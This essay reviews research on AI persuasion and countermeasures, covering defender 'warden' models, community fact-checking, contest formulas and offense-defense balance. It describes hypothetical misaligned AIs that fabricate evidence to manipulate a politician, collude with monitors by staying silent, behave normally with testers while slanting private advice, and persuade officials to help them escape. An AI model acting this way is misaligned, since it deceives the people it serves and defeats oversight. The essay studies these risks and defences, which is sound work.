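The 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, on the online forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that would be harder to counter than any in these experiments. In the post's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that her longtime adviser is undermining her. The AI has been right about many surprising things, including an infrastructure bill where ignoring the AI cost the state $40 million. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent, a think-tank report criticises his record, and constituents send angry emails. AI has shaped or fabricated much of this material, and when she asks the AI for counterarguments, it gives her the weakest ones.

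The author thinks an AI could persuade most people of something slightly beyond what they would normally accept, but doesn't expect it to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. The lie would look like all the AI's other advice, so people would have no reason to check it. A second AI that exposes the first could help, but the author doubts that this is likely by default.

In the experiments, the second AI always tried to expose the lie because the researchers had instructed it to look for manipulation. It might not do so in commercial use, where a chatbot's developer might have less reason to build a strict monitor for its own product. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore argue for a monitor that someone else runs.

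If a weak warden model protects nearly as well as a strong one, people could choose a defender for its trustworthiness rather than its ability. In the simulations, Gemma 3 4B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, had one of the best trade-offs between stopping dishonest advisers and sparing honest ones. Running the warden locally would also avoid sending private conversations to another company.

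The second AI must also be able to detect the lie, and the evidence mostly supports the post on this point. The warden read a single conversation of about ten turns, which contained everything the adviser did. The politician's AI works for months through her staff, her reading and her inbox, so a warden that saw only her chats would miss most of what it did. Like an opponent in a debate, the warden would also struggle with true but selective evidence. The experiments with labels suggest that models are bad at recognising subtle manipulation from text alone.

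None of the defenders faced an adviser with a long record of being right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had learned that an adviser was always right were especially willing to believe it when it began to lie. Against such an adviser, a warden would have to persuade the politician to doubt her best source, possibly with one short note. Nobody has tested whether the 35-point protection would hold in that case.

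The two AIs might also collude. The simulations come closest to testing this. The strong warden was the same model as the dishonest adviser, yet it protected users better than the other wardens did, so sharing a model does not by itself make two AIs cooperate against the user. But the adviser's goal came from instructions the warden did not share, and the two could not communicate. Collusion is more plausible if both models acquired the same goal in training, for instance because a foreign state had tampered with the training data, a case the author considers.

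A colluding defender would only have to stay silent, and would then look the same as an honest defender with nothing to report. An inspector could replay conversations known to be manipulative and count how often the defender objects, although a capable model might recognise the test. One proposal is to give the job to AIs with conflicting goals, and to make coordination harder by preventing copies of one AI from sharing a large memory across a government. Models from different developers are less likely to share a hidden goal, though they may still share ordinary mistakes.

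Finally, the author worries that people who watch AIs disagree may become paralysed, distrust all of them or put too much faith in one. The experiments show little sign of paralysis, though participants had to decide at the end, so they could not show it by delaying. The people who offered a coding assistant one file instead of a folder found a sensible compromise between two pieces of advice. In the labelling experiment, confidence in the belief under discussion rose by about 11 points whether or not people saw labels.

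General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups of the labelling experiment after the researchers revealed the hidden goal, and people who had seen the labels became more doubtful that such assistants have users' best interests in mind. Another reasonable worry is that people will trust one AI too much. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and its notes changed about a third of the decisions in which the adviser was dishonest. A manipulator who controlled the warden would have considerable influence, and no one has yet measured how well people resist a dishonest warden.

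The author also expects people who distrust their AIs to lose out to people who trust them, because checking takes time. But in the Watchdog experiment, participants could dismiss the most effective warning with a click, which suggests that useful protection doesn't have to slow people down much. That experiment, like the others, measured a defender's effect in a single session. People tend to stop noticing warnings that they see every day, and they would have good reason to ignore a warden that often flags honest advisers.

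## Whether the opposing case reaches people

In the experiments on defender models, the researchers made sure that each warning appeared on the participant's screen. Outside an experiment, people who hear a persuader may not hear the reply. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is reassured because he thinks "any persuasion by a language model is unlikely to happen in a vacuum", since people persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election campaign.

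That is a fair description of a presidential race, but in smaller contests many people hear only one side. Suppose the swimming-pool supporter and the residents' group each reach 20% of the town, and neither knows whom the other has visited. About 4% of residents hear both, so four out of five people who listened to the supporter never hear the other side. If the two sides are equally persuasive, average opinion doesn't change, and the campaigns would appear in a poll to have offset each other. But if some of her figures are wrong, most of the people she misled still believe them.

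### Ten minutes of attention

In the 2025 experiments co-led by Ben Tappin, a psychologist at the London School of Economics (LSE), researchers paid the British participants to talk with a chatbot, typically for nine to 14 minutes. Tappin and his colleagues doubt that many people would do this unpaid. Conversational AI is most persuasive when people engage at length with dense arguments, but LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers think this condition may also be the hardest to reproduce in the real world.

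In a small recruitment test, researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who talked with it. The advertisement reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of less than 1%. If each of those conversations moved the user's opinion by 10 points, the average shift among everyone the advertisement reached would be about a tenth of a point.

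Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites people's scarce attention as one reason to expect AI to have only a limited effect on elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that persuasive messages still have to get through to people who already face more political content than they can take in.

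People countering manipulation compete with manipulators for the same limited time. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that represented one party's supporters and sometimes took a position they did not expect from that party. The researchers warn that committed partisans may be unlikely to seek out such a chatbot outside a study. The people most willing to have their beliefs checked are probably not the ones who most need it. Short replies have an advantage because they take less time, and in the conspiracy experiments a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue.

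People who ask a general-purpose assistant to plan a holiday or summarise a report are already giving it their attention, and politics or a procurement decision can come up along the way. People's limited attention therefore protects them mainly from persuaders who have to start the conversation.

### How people react to AI outreach

People who dislike being contacted by an AI might refuse to talk to it, or hold it against whoever sent it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested both possibilities with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them and then read a description of planned outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them. The descriptions varied in whether the contact would come from a human campaigner or a chatbot, and whether it aimed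 to inform or to persuade. Participants rated the outreach on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

| Rating | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Threat to one's freedom of opinion | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
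| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those in willingness for chatbots in both countries and for persuasion in the United States. People thought worse of a campaign that used a chatbot but were not significantly less willing to talk to it. Willingness was already low, at 3.58 out of 7 in the United States and 3.80 in the United Kingdom, so it may have had little room to fall.

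A campaign that replaced its canvassers with chatbots might therefore reach about as many people but lose some of their trust. It might also reach different people, since British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because they would not have to argue with a person. But people's responses to a written description of a conversation are a weak guide to whether they would take part in one.

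The loss of trust matters less to a manipulator who hides behind false names than to an organisation with a reputation. The penalty for using AI was larger when the outreach was meant to inform, especially in the United Kingdom. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that the organisations whose outreach seems most legitimate may have the most to lose. An election authority that used a chatbot to correct a rumour could lose more trust than a party that used one to win votes.

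### Journalists and fact-checkers

Most people will never talk with a corrective chatbot, but they may see a correction in the news or beneath a post. Journalists mostly catch what a persuader does in public, and they reach a large audience when the contest is already prominent. Erikson (2026) points out in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that local races get less coverage. If the local paper spends a week checking the pool supporter's claims about running costs, its article reaches only the residents who read the paper.

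Professional fact-checkers examine claims one at a time. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on Community Notes, a cheaper alternative that X introduced in 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

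Volunteer and professional fact-checkers often reach the same verdict when they judge the same post. Volunteers concentrate on accounts with many followers, while professionals are more likely to check less influential ones. About one in twenty volunteer notes cites a fact-checking source, so some professional work reaches readers through the volunteers.

The main weakness of notes on posts is that they are slow. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measured how long posts took to receive a helpful note, and *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts.

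| What researchers measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a post's first helpful note | Median 15.3 hours, average 65.7 | *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* |
| Wait for anyone to write a note on a health post | Median 10.4 hours | *Beyond the Crowd* |
| Further wait for a verdict on that note | Median 7.2 hours | *Beyond the Crowd* |
| Health notes that never received enough ratings | 87.9% | *Beyond the Crowd* |
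| Posts with a proposed note on which none became public | 91% | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Helpful notes in place by a post's half-life | 13.5% | Mohammadi and colleagues |

According to one study in the review, a note takes about 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Only the remaining 20% can see the note when they first see the post. If only 9% of posts with a proposed note ever get a public one, then about 2% of the people who see such posts see a correction with them (0.20 × 0.09). In the formula for the net shift, a correction as persuasive as the post itself would then undo about 2% of the post's effect. This estimate is rough because the 20% and 9% figures come from different studies and widely shared posts may get notes faster.

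People do answer false posts much sooner than that. In another study from the review, which covered more than 2.2 million posts, 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours. But those replies appear among all the others beneath the post, where many readers never look, so most of the audience probably missed them.

### What a correction changes

Once a note is public, it reduces sharing. In tests by X's own researchers, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post, and a later study found that reposts fell by nearly half. But most of a post's audience has already seen it by the time a note appears, so halving the remaining spread would reduce the total audience by only about a tenth.

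There is less evidence on belief, because most of these studies count reposts and replies. One experiment found that notes were particularly good at reducing belief in rumours that people wanted to be true. Showing related news articles worked better for frightening rumours. Notes also increased moral outrage in replies by 16%.

Corrections don't seem to discourage the people who post false claims. Some earlier research found that users posted less often after receiving notes. But a newer study, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), estimated that the change in weekly posting was close to zero for both large and small accounts. Shame or caution might still restrain some human authors, but not automated accounts.

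### Too few people to judge the corrections

Language models could write notes within seconds, and *Beyond the Crowd* proposes using them to speed up both writing and evaluation. But writing may no longer be the bottleneck. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that volunteers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings hardly changed, so the extra notes competed for the same raters, much as extra campaign messages compete for the same voters.

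X also lets ordinary readers request a note. *Request a Note* (2025) estimates that requests probably prompted notes on only 12.1% of requested posts, partly because volunteers had usually written a note before the alerts went out.

The rule that opponents must agree further delays notes on political subjects. It keeps one party's supporters from using notes against the other, but it also holds back accurate notes on the most divisive claims, so a fiercely fought contest can still have few public corrections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election never reached users.

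A manipulator could exploit the rule. In simulations with more than 15,000 artificial sets of ratings, a small share of biased raters was enough to keep helpful notes from appearing. New volunteers start by rating notes, though X requires them to have a verified phone number, a clean record and six months of activity on the site. Someone who had prepared accounts in advance could suppress corrections without arguing against them.

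Corrections also tend to stay on the platform where they first appear. *Community Notes Across Platforms* matched claims that had received helpful notes on X with Bluesky posts over two weeks in May and June. Some of these posts appeared after the note was public on X, so Bluesky could have reused the note immediately.

### Takedowns and warnings from platforms

Fact-checkers judge claims, whereas a platform can look at the accounts behind them and remove those working together. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) argue that platforms should look for coordination more than for false content. AI can now vary the wording and personality of each account, so an individual post may show nothing unusual.

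The report illustrates the threat with a week-long campaign in which a group of AI agents spreads fear about heart medication. One fake account poses as an authority, another as an anxious patient, and a third as a sceptic whose reasonable-sounding questions the others are ready to answer. The report says the campaign reached 85,000 people and that 347 real users began repeating its claims, but it gives no method for either figure, so the campaign is best read as a scenario.

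The invented sceptic is the most worrying detail for anyone judging how contested a field is, because counting the voices on each side would make the field look contested when a single persuader controls all of them. Readers see what looks like a real debate that one side happens to win. Weak opposing arguments may help the stronger side, as the framing experiments suggested, and people who have seen an objection answered are harder to win back when a real opponent raises it.

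Taking down the accounts prevents them from contacting anyone new, but people who have already read the posts may never learn that the conversation was staged. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also warn that aggressive removal can seem to confirm a conspiracy theory. An AI developer can close the account of a customer who runs such a campaign, but not if the operator runs an open model on its own computers. In Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia's tests, an open model with its safety training removed produced misinformation in response to 80% of adversarial requests, compared with 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

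A chatbot company can show every user a warning before they type anything. The two American studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested such warnings on 1,992 and 1,216 people, who then talked with a model instructed to change their views. Across the pooled tests, the warnings cut persuasion by about 46%, measured immediately after the conversation.

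What the warning says seems to matter. Merely identifying the source as AI may do little to reduce persuasion, as Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) report in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that British participants were persuaded less when told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. One version of the notice also showed the chatbot's exact instructions. The researchers chose 60 policy positions on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so there was a sizeable effect to reduce. This may partly explain why disclosure had no clear effect in the conspiracy experiments. Only a chatbot's operator can easily add such a notice, and a manipulative operator has a strong incentive to leave it out.

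### The assistant as gatekeeper

An AI assistant that summarises a person's news, sorts her mail and answers her questions helps decide which messages reach her. If the same assistant is also trying to persuade her, it can leave out the opposing case instead of having to rebut it.

Suppose the residents' group sends a six-page letter about the pool's running costs, and a resident's assistant summarises it as "a letter opposing the pool". The summary is accurate, so neither a fact-checker nor a defender model would find an error in it. In the formula for the net shift, the group's message is still strong, but its reach among people who use that assistant falls almost to zero. The assistant could also pass on only the group's weakest argument, which might reduce the group's influence even more.

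According to Erikson, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to help them decide before the British local elections in May 2026, and one in seven was open to the idea. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, one citizen in ten planned to do so. Asking for voting advice is a more deliberate step than reading a news summary that an assistant wrote. Most voters still have many other sources, such as leaflets, television and neighbours, that can supply what a chatbot omits. An official whose assistant sorts everything that arrives in her office has fewer ways to learn what it leaves out.

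Assistants already favor some options over others even when no one intends it, and this hurts the neglected options as much as deliberate omission would. The Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before the 2025 election and found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and largely ignored the political middle. In a follow-up on municipal elections, the chatbots recommended local parties much less than national ones. Erikson attributes this to how little information the models have about local parties.

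Deliberate steering can have a strong effect, at least when little is at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people each chose one of five books. Choosing at random, they would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Across the five versions of the experiment, the share who picked one ranged from 22.4%, which was not distinguishable from chance, to 61.1%. People would presumably be harder to steer on a vote or a contract than on a book. Companies have a motive to try, since OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Erikson worries that sponsored political content could follow.

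Campaigns have started trying to get chatbots to present their case to voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of Denver's regional transport authority. When voters asked chatbots about the race, the chatbots seemed to have no information on it. The candidate created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race. Jordan Haines, whose organisation helps candidates track what chatbots say about them, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control". He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a race with so few sources.

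In Denver, the candidate's solution made everyone's case available to the chatbots. A less scrupulous candidate could have posted only his own profile, and a manipulator could likewise publish only one side's case on an obscure ballot measure or a technical standard. The chatbots would then pass on a one-sided account without being manipulative themselves, because the other side had published nothing for them to find.

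### Public campaigns and private conversations

A television advertisement reaches supporters and opponents alike, so the people it attacks can record it, check it and reply to everyone who saw it. Crowd-written notes also depend on someone seeing the post. A chatbot conversation, however, happens on one person's screen. The residents' group can pick up a copy of the supporter's leaflet, but it can't read what a chatbot told each of 500 households, and the chatbot may have used a different argument with each one.

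Outsiders can test a chatbot by asking it questions, as the Dutch authority did. A Marketplace reporter did the same on a smaller scale when he asked ChatGPT about a campaign-finance measure on the California ballot and got irrelevant information. Such tests work well for detecting a bias that appears in everyone's answers. They would probably miss a model that behaves normally with journalists and regulators but slants its advice only for an official about to sign a contract.

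People can still compare what they have heard. In the framing experiments, such discussion undid the effect of one-sided messages only when people had read different versions. Neighbours could therefore discover that a chatbot had told each of them a different story, but if they all use one popular assistant with a consistent slant, talking to each other may only make them more certain.

When a chatbot tries to persuade someone in private, the company that runs it often keeps logs, and the user may be able to reread the conversation. But normally only the company and the user can read these records, and neither has much reason to look until something has gone wrong, which may be after people have voted.

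Some decisions don't need an opposing message, because the person who has to agree can refuse. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an open-source maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared piece of software, rejected a code change despite pressure to accept it. A maintainer can read and check the code himself, but an official who relies on a private summary of a bid can check the bid only if she asks for it.

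## The balance when both sides have capable models

Even if the opposing case reaches everyone the persuader reaches and both sides use equally capable AI systems, their influence may not cancel out. Whether it does depends on how much work each side must do to undo the other's influence, and one side may have to do much more than the other.

The offense-defense balance is how much effort or capability a defender needs to neutralize a given amount from an attacker. If the residents' group has to spend three hours answering every hour the swimming-pool supporter spends on doorsteps, the balance favors her, and the group would still be at a disadvantage if both sides had the same chatbot. The term comes from military studies, where it first described how easily one army could take another's territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that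 the balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. Persuasion therefore has many balances, and we can infer little about the one for a building permit from the one for a presidential election.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no built-in balance between offense and defense. On this view, strategy and politics largely decide whether an invention helps attackers or defenders, and even a defensive weapon such as an anti-ballistic missile can make a conflict less stable. Persuasive AI fits this description, since the same model could talk one person out of a conspiracy theory and another into a bad investment.

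### A formula for contests

Economists describe rivalries of this kind with contest functions, which turn each competitor's effort into a probability of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list tournaments, lobbying, armed conflict and sport among their uses. The best-known version, applied to two persuaders A and B, is:

A's share of influence = aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ)

A's share is the chance that an initially undecided listener ends up on A's side. The variables a and b are each side's effective effort, which combines how much it persuades and how well, and r determines how strongly an advantage in effort affects the share. If A's effective effort is twice B's and r is 1, A's share is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If r is 3, the same advantage counts as eight to one, and A's share is 8 / (8 + 1), or 89%.

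| Effort | A's share at r = 1 | A's share at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Equal, after both grow tenfold | 50% | 50% |
| A makes 10% more | 52% | 57% |
| A makes twice as much | 67% | 89% |
| A makes ten times as much | 91% | 99.9% |

No experiment has measured r for AI persuasion. The framing experiments hint that r is above 1, because a weak argument did almost nothing against a strong one. At r = 1, an argument a fifth as strong as its rival should win over one undecided listener in six, whereas at r = 3 it should win over fewer than one in a hundred.

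Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive the formula from the way an audience might weigh evidence. They imagine a court that hears a plaintiff and a defendant and revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The court responds to the ratio between the two sides' evidence, much as people judge brightness and loudness by ratios, and r measures how sensitive it is to that ratio. With r set to 1, the result is easiest to read as odds:

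odds for A = starting odds × odds from the truth × (A's effort / B's effort)

The middle term accounts for convincing evidence being easier to find for a true claim. Suppose residents are evenly undecided about the pool's running costs, and being right gives the residents' group a two-to-one advantage. With equal effort, the group convinces 67% of them. If the supporter makes four times the group's effort, the odds become 1 × ½ × 4, or two to one for her, and she convinces 67% despite being wrong. The court in the model errs in the same way, because it judges the evidence it sees without considering how much each side spent producing it.

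The debates about COVID-19 claims give a rough idea of how large the truth term might be. The debaters were copies of one model, and the odds that a judge was right rose from about 1.7 to 2.3, a factor of about 1.4. If the truth term accounts for that rise, a dishonest debater would have needed about 1.4 times the honest one's effective effort to leave the judges where they started. The estimate comes from 68 people and debaters with good sources, so the factor could easily be lower elsewhere.

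Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider a court that finds for the plaintiff only if it is sufficiently sure. If the two sides know little about the court's starting view, a 90% standard means the plaintiff needs nine times the defendant's evidence for an even chance of winning. An official who must be 90% sure before signing a contract has similar protection against someone who wants her signature, but the same rule for permits helps a manipulator who wants her to refuse one.

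If both sides know the court's initial beliefs exactly, the contest becomes all or nothing, and slightly more evidence can decide it. A chatbot that has spent ten minutes learning a listener's views comes closer to this case than a leaflet does. But tailoring messages to the listener added little in the British experiments, so the danger is theoretical for now.

### What the formula leaves out

Taken literally, the formula gives 100% of the influence to any persuader with no opponent, even one who delivers a single leaflet. It describes how two sides divide the people who can still change their minds, but not how many such people there are, so 67% of the influence in a saturated presidential race may change almost no votes.

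A second formula from Skaperdas and Vaidya avoids the leaflet problem. Effort gives each side only a chance of finding a convincing piece of evidence, and the result depends on the difference between the two sides' chances. A lone persuader who makes little effort does barely better than 50%. Since no chance can exceed 100%, a two-to-one lead in effort matters less as both sides become nearly certain to find something. This formula is closer to the subtraction in the formula for the net shift.

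Both formulas take each side's effort as given, but people try harder when they have more at stake. Suppose each side keeps adding effort until another pound's worth would gain it less than a pound. At r = 1, the ratio of their efforts then equals the ratio of their stakes. A contractor who would gain £3 million from a decision, facing opponents who would lose £1 million, ends up with 75% of the influence even if everyone uses the same model. The imbalance may be worse if the opponents are 10,000 residents who would each lose £100, because they may never organise.

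### What happens when both sides scale up

In the contest formula, tenfold growth on both sides leaves the balance unchanged, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such growth can change it. They criticise definitions that treat the balance as a fixed ratio, under which an attacker who needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defences would need exactly $6 million to beat $2 million. They instead divide the defender's investment by the minimum the attacker must invest to reach a given level of success, and ask how this ratio changes as the defender invests more.

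One of their examples concerns software flaws. An attacker benefits from a flaw only if the defender hasn't already found it. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds some at random, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws is the number it finds multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed.

| Flaws each side finds (of ten) | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
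| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides get equally better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and the defender benefits after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A simple model of invasions shows the same pattern. While armies are small, an attacker can mass its troops at a thinly held point, as Germany did in 1940 by going around the fortified Maginot Line. Once armies are large enough for the defender to hold the whole border in strength, the attacker has no thinly held point to target.

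They give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern, and persuasion meets them only in part. One is that the attacker can find gaps at low levels of investment, which is clearly possible because few people follow most decisions. Another is that success at one point is enough for success overall, which holds when the target is a single official but not when it is an electorate.

The two conditions about strong defences are harder to meet. A defender who fully covers a point must stop nearly every attack there, but in the experiment with people, dishonest advisers still succeeded in 30% of conversations despite the warden. The defender must also be able to cover every point eventually. A defender model could in principle monitor every conversation, but it couldn't prepare a refutation of every possible argument, because a persuader can always produce another.

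Missile defence may be the better comparison. If interceptors hit 70% of incoming missiles and each side launches ten, three missiles get through, and if each side launches a hundred, thirty do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to stop every missile, so they expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. Similarly, if a warden in every chatbot conversation missed a fixed fraction of manipulation, ten times as many conversations would mean ten times as many successful manipulations.

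Human attention limits how much manipulation can reach people, whereas missile attacks have no such limit. People can hold only so many conversations a day, and they make few large decisions in a year. More AI effort on both sides probably helps manipulators at first, while most conversations have no defender. Once defenders are everywhere, the outcome depends on how much manipulation each one misses.

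The argument extends Garfinkel and Dafoe's work, which left attacks that rely on deceiving people for later study. Another of their results suggests that the defence benefits when both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because fewer flaws are then known only to the attacker. A defender built on the persuader's model might likewise anticipate its arguments, which could be why the warden that shared a model with the simulated adviser did slightly better than the weaker wardens.

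### Whether rivals reveal more than partners would

Competition between persuaders might also help people by bringing out more information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) compares what persuaders reveal when each acts in its own interest with what they would reveal if they colluded. The effect of competition is ambiguous in general, but the paper identifies a condition under which competing persuaders never reveal less than colluding ones would, whatever their goals.

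The condition is that each persuader, acting alone, can bring about any more informative outcome that the whole group could have produced, whatever the others disclose. Suppose a builder and a sports club would commission a traffic survey for the pool if they colluded. If they compete and nobody has commissioned one, at least one of them must stand to gain from it, because their combined gain is positive. That one can pay for the survey alone, so the lack of a survey cannot last.

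The reasoning fails when neither side's information is enough on its own. Suppose the builder has the cost figures, the club has the membership figures, and residents need both to judge whether fees will cover the costs. If the two sides collude, they might publish both sets together, but if they compete, each might keep quiet because publishing only one set would hurt whoever published it.

Capable models on both sides could bring public debates closer to meeting the condition, since each side can find and explain almost any public fact. They don't help when only one party has the deciding facts. Even when the guarantee applies, it only ensures that rivals reveal at least as much as colluders would, which may be very little. The theory also assumes that persuaders choose which facts to reveal but cannot lie about them, so it applies better to selective truth than to the inaccurate claims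 in the chatbot experiments.

Related models predict better outcomes for a customer when persuaders compete to win them. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rivals try to win one person's business by disclosing the quality of their proposals. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit they disclose everything. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a person picks just one of several persuaders and receives the whole benefit of the information if the persuaders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

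If so, someone choosing between AI assistants would gain from the competition without consulting more than one. But they have to know how informative each assistant is before choosing. Participants who received no feedback on their advisers' accuracy couldn't tell a reliable adviser from one that was always wrong.

### Where the two sides differ

In practice attackers and defenders seldom face the same conditions, even with the same model.

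| Difference | Side it tends to favor | What it changes in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | Either | How much of each side's effect is left when people decide |
| Secrecy | Attacker | Delays or prevents any reply |
| Freedom to lie or break the law | Attacker | Gives it more ways to reach people |
| Choice of target | Attacker | Lets it pick a place where the defender is weak |
| Credibility and institutional backing | Defender | Makes each reply count for more and changes the rules |
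| More compute | Whoever has it | The amount of persuading, more than its quality |
| A lead in capability | Whoever has it | The quality of the persuading |

Moving first can help either side, as the experiments on timing and inoculation showed. The attacker's more dependable advantage is that it always knows when its campaign has started.

Secrecy lengthens that head start. In *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) contrast manipulators who steal or invent identities with defenders who, they argue, must be open about who they are and what they want. Openness would weaken the manipulator more. If a warning made one of two equal persuaders 46% less effective, as in the American studies, the contest formula at r = 1 would lower that persuader's share from 50% to 35%. Honest persuaders seem to lose less, since disclosure had no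 clear effect in the conspiracy experiments.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a case from April 2024. After a man stabbed shoppers at a Sydney mall, anonymous, antisemitic and pro-Kremlin accounts spent about 14 hours blaming an innocent student, and a television news outlet repeated the claim. Many people posted corrections. A pro-Putin influencer who had spread the student's name later apologised but blamed the police for identifying the attacker too slowly. Although he had an obvious motive to shift the blame, the delay does show the difficulty defenders face, because it takes longer to establish who carried out an attack than to make a false accusation.

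Freedom to lie helps an attacker less than one might expect, since the model that researchers told to invent facts was no more persuasive. Lying mostly saves time. Freedom to break the law probably matters more. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, observe that an attacking AI could spread to hacked servers and use stolen money to hire people. A defensive AI's owners would be liable if it did the same.

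Otto and SammyDMartin consider the forms a lawful defender could take and find a limit in each. A security company has few rights outside its clients' own systems. An AI police force could act only after someone broke a law, and only on its own territory. They single out manipulation as a way an AI might gain power without committing a crime, which would leave the police no grounds to step in. They see the same problem when an AI's owner approves of what it is doing.

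The defender has advantages that a hidden attacker lacks. Otto and SammyDMartin list money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that defenders can press for changes to a platform's design and rules, while manipulators can only use it. Using these powers is politically risky because people whose posts disappear feel censored at once, whereas the damage from manipulation builds up slowly and is hard to trace, so a defender's mistakes attract more blame. These claims come from a literature review, a scenario and workshops with ten experts, and nobody has measured how much the powers help.

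More compute seems to make a model only slightly more persuasive in any one conversation. The British estimate was that ten times the computing power adds 1.6 points to an average effect of 9.4. If one-sided effects are used to measure effective effort, a model with that advantage would have 54% of the influence in a contest with its rival at r = 1, and 62% at r = 3. Compute matters more for holding many conversations at once, or for testing many arguments before using one.

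A lead in capability can matter more. In the comparison with professional canvassers, the AI's effect alone was 12.8 points and theirs was 6.9. The formula gives the AI 65% of the influence at r = 1 and 86% at r = 3, so a town that answered an AI campaign with human volunteers could expect to lose most of the undecided residents. This may not apply to a defender that only needs to raise doubts, since weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones in the simulations. Who holds the lead will vary. A government working with a leading developer would probably have better models than a criminal group running open ones, but if the developer's newest model is itself the manipulator, the defenders may have nothing to match it.

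### Persuasion and the single breach

Otto and SammyDMartin ask whether defensive AI could stop an AI system capable of taking over. Their most pessimistic argument is based on the attacker's choice of target. Defenders have to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. The usual answer is to stack several imperfect defences so that each covers gaps in the others. They reply with what they call the single domain theorem, which holds that if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, its defeats elsewhere make no difference.

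They rate biology as strongly favoring offense and computer security as moderately favoring it. For persuasion, they rate the balance as unclear, perhaps favoring offense when the target is the public and depending on context when the target is an individual. They call all these ratings speculative. They leave open whether truth prevails, whether AI can overcome strong convictions, and whether defensive AI can reliably counter manipulation. Later experiments partly answer these questions. People who opposed a policy often switched sides, and defender models roughly halved a dishonest adviser's success.

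The theorem is less worrying for mass persuasion than for biology or computer security, because persuasion has no single decisive breach. A released pathogen spreads by itself, and an intruder in a computer network may control all of it within hours. Someone trying to sway a vote would have to win over many people separately and keep them persuaded until the decision. Shifts in opinion amount to a few points, fade over months and show up in polls while there is still time to respond, and a new majority can often reverse a bad vote.

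This reply fails when one person's consent is enough. Otto and SammyDMartin give the example of an AI that escapes from its training environment and then convinces someone to copy it onto a system connected to a weapon of mass destruction. If 100 officials can each approve such a step alone, and a manipulator has an independent 1% chance of persuading each one, the chance that at least one agrees is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If each approval requires two officials, the chance of getting any one approval falls to one in 10,000, and the chance of getting at least one out of 100 falls to about 1%.

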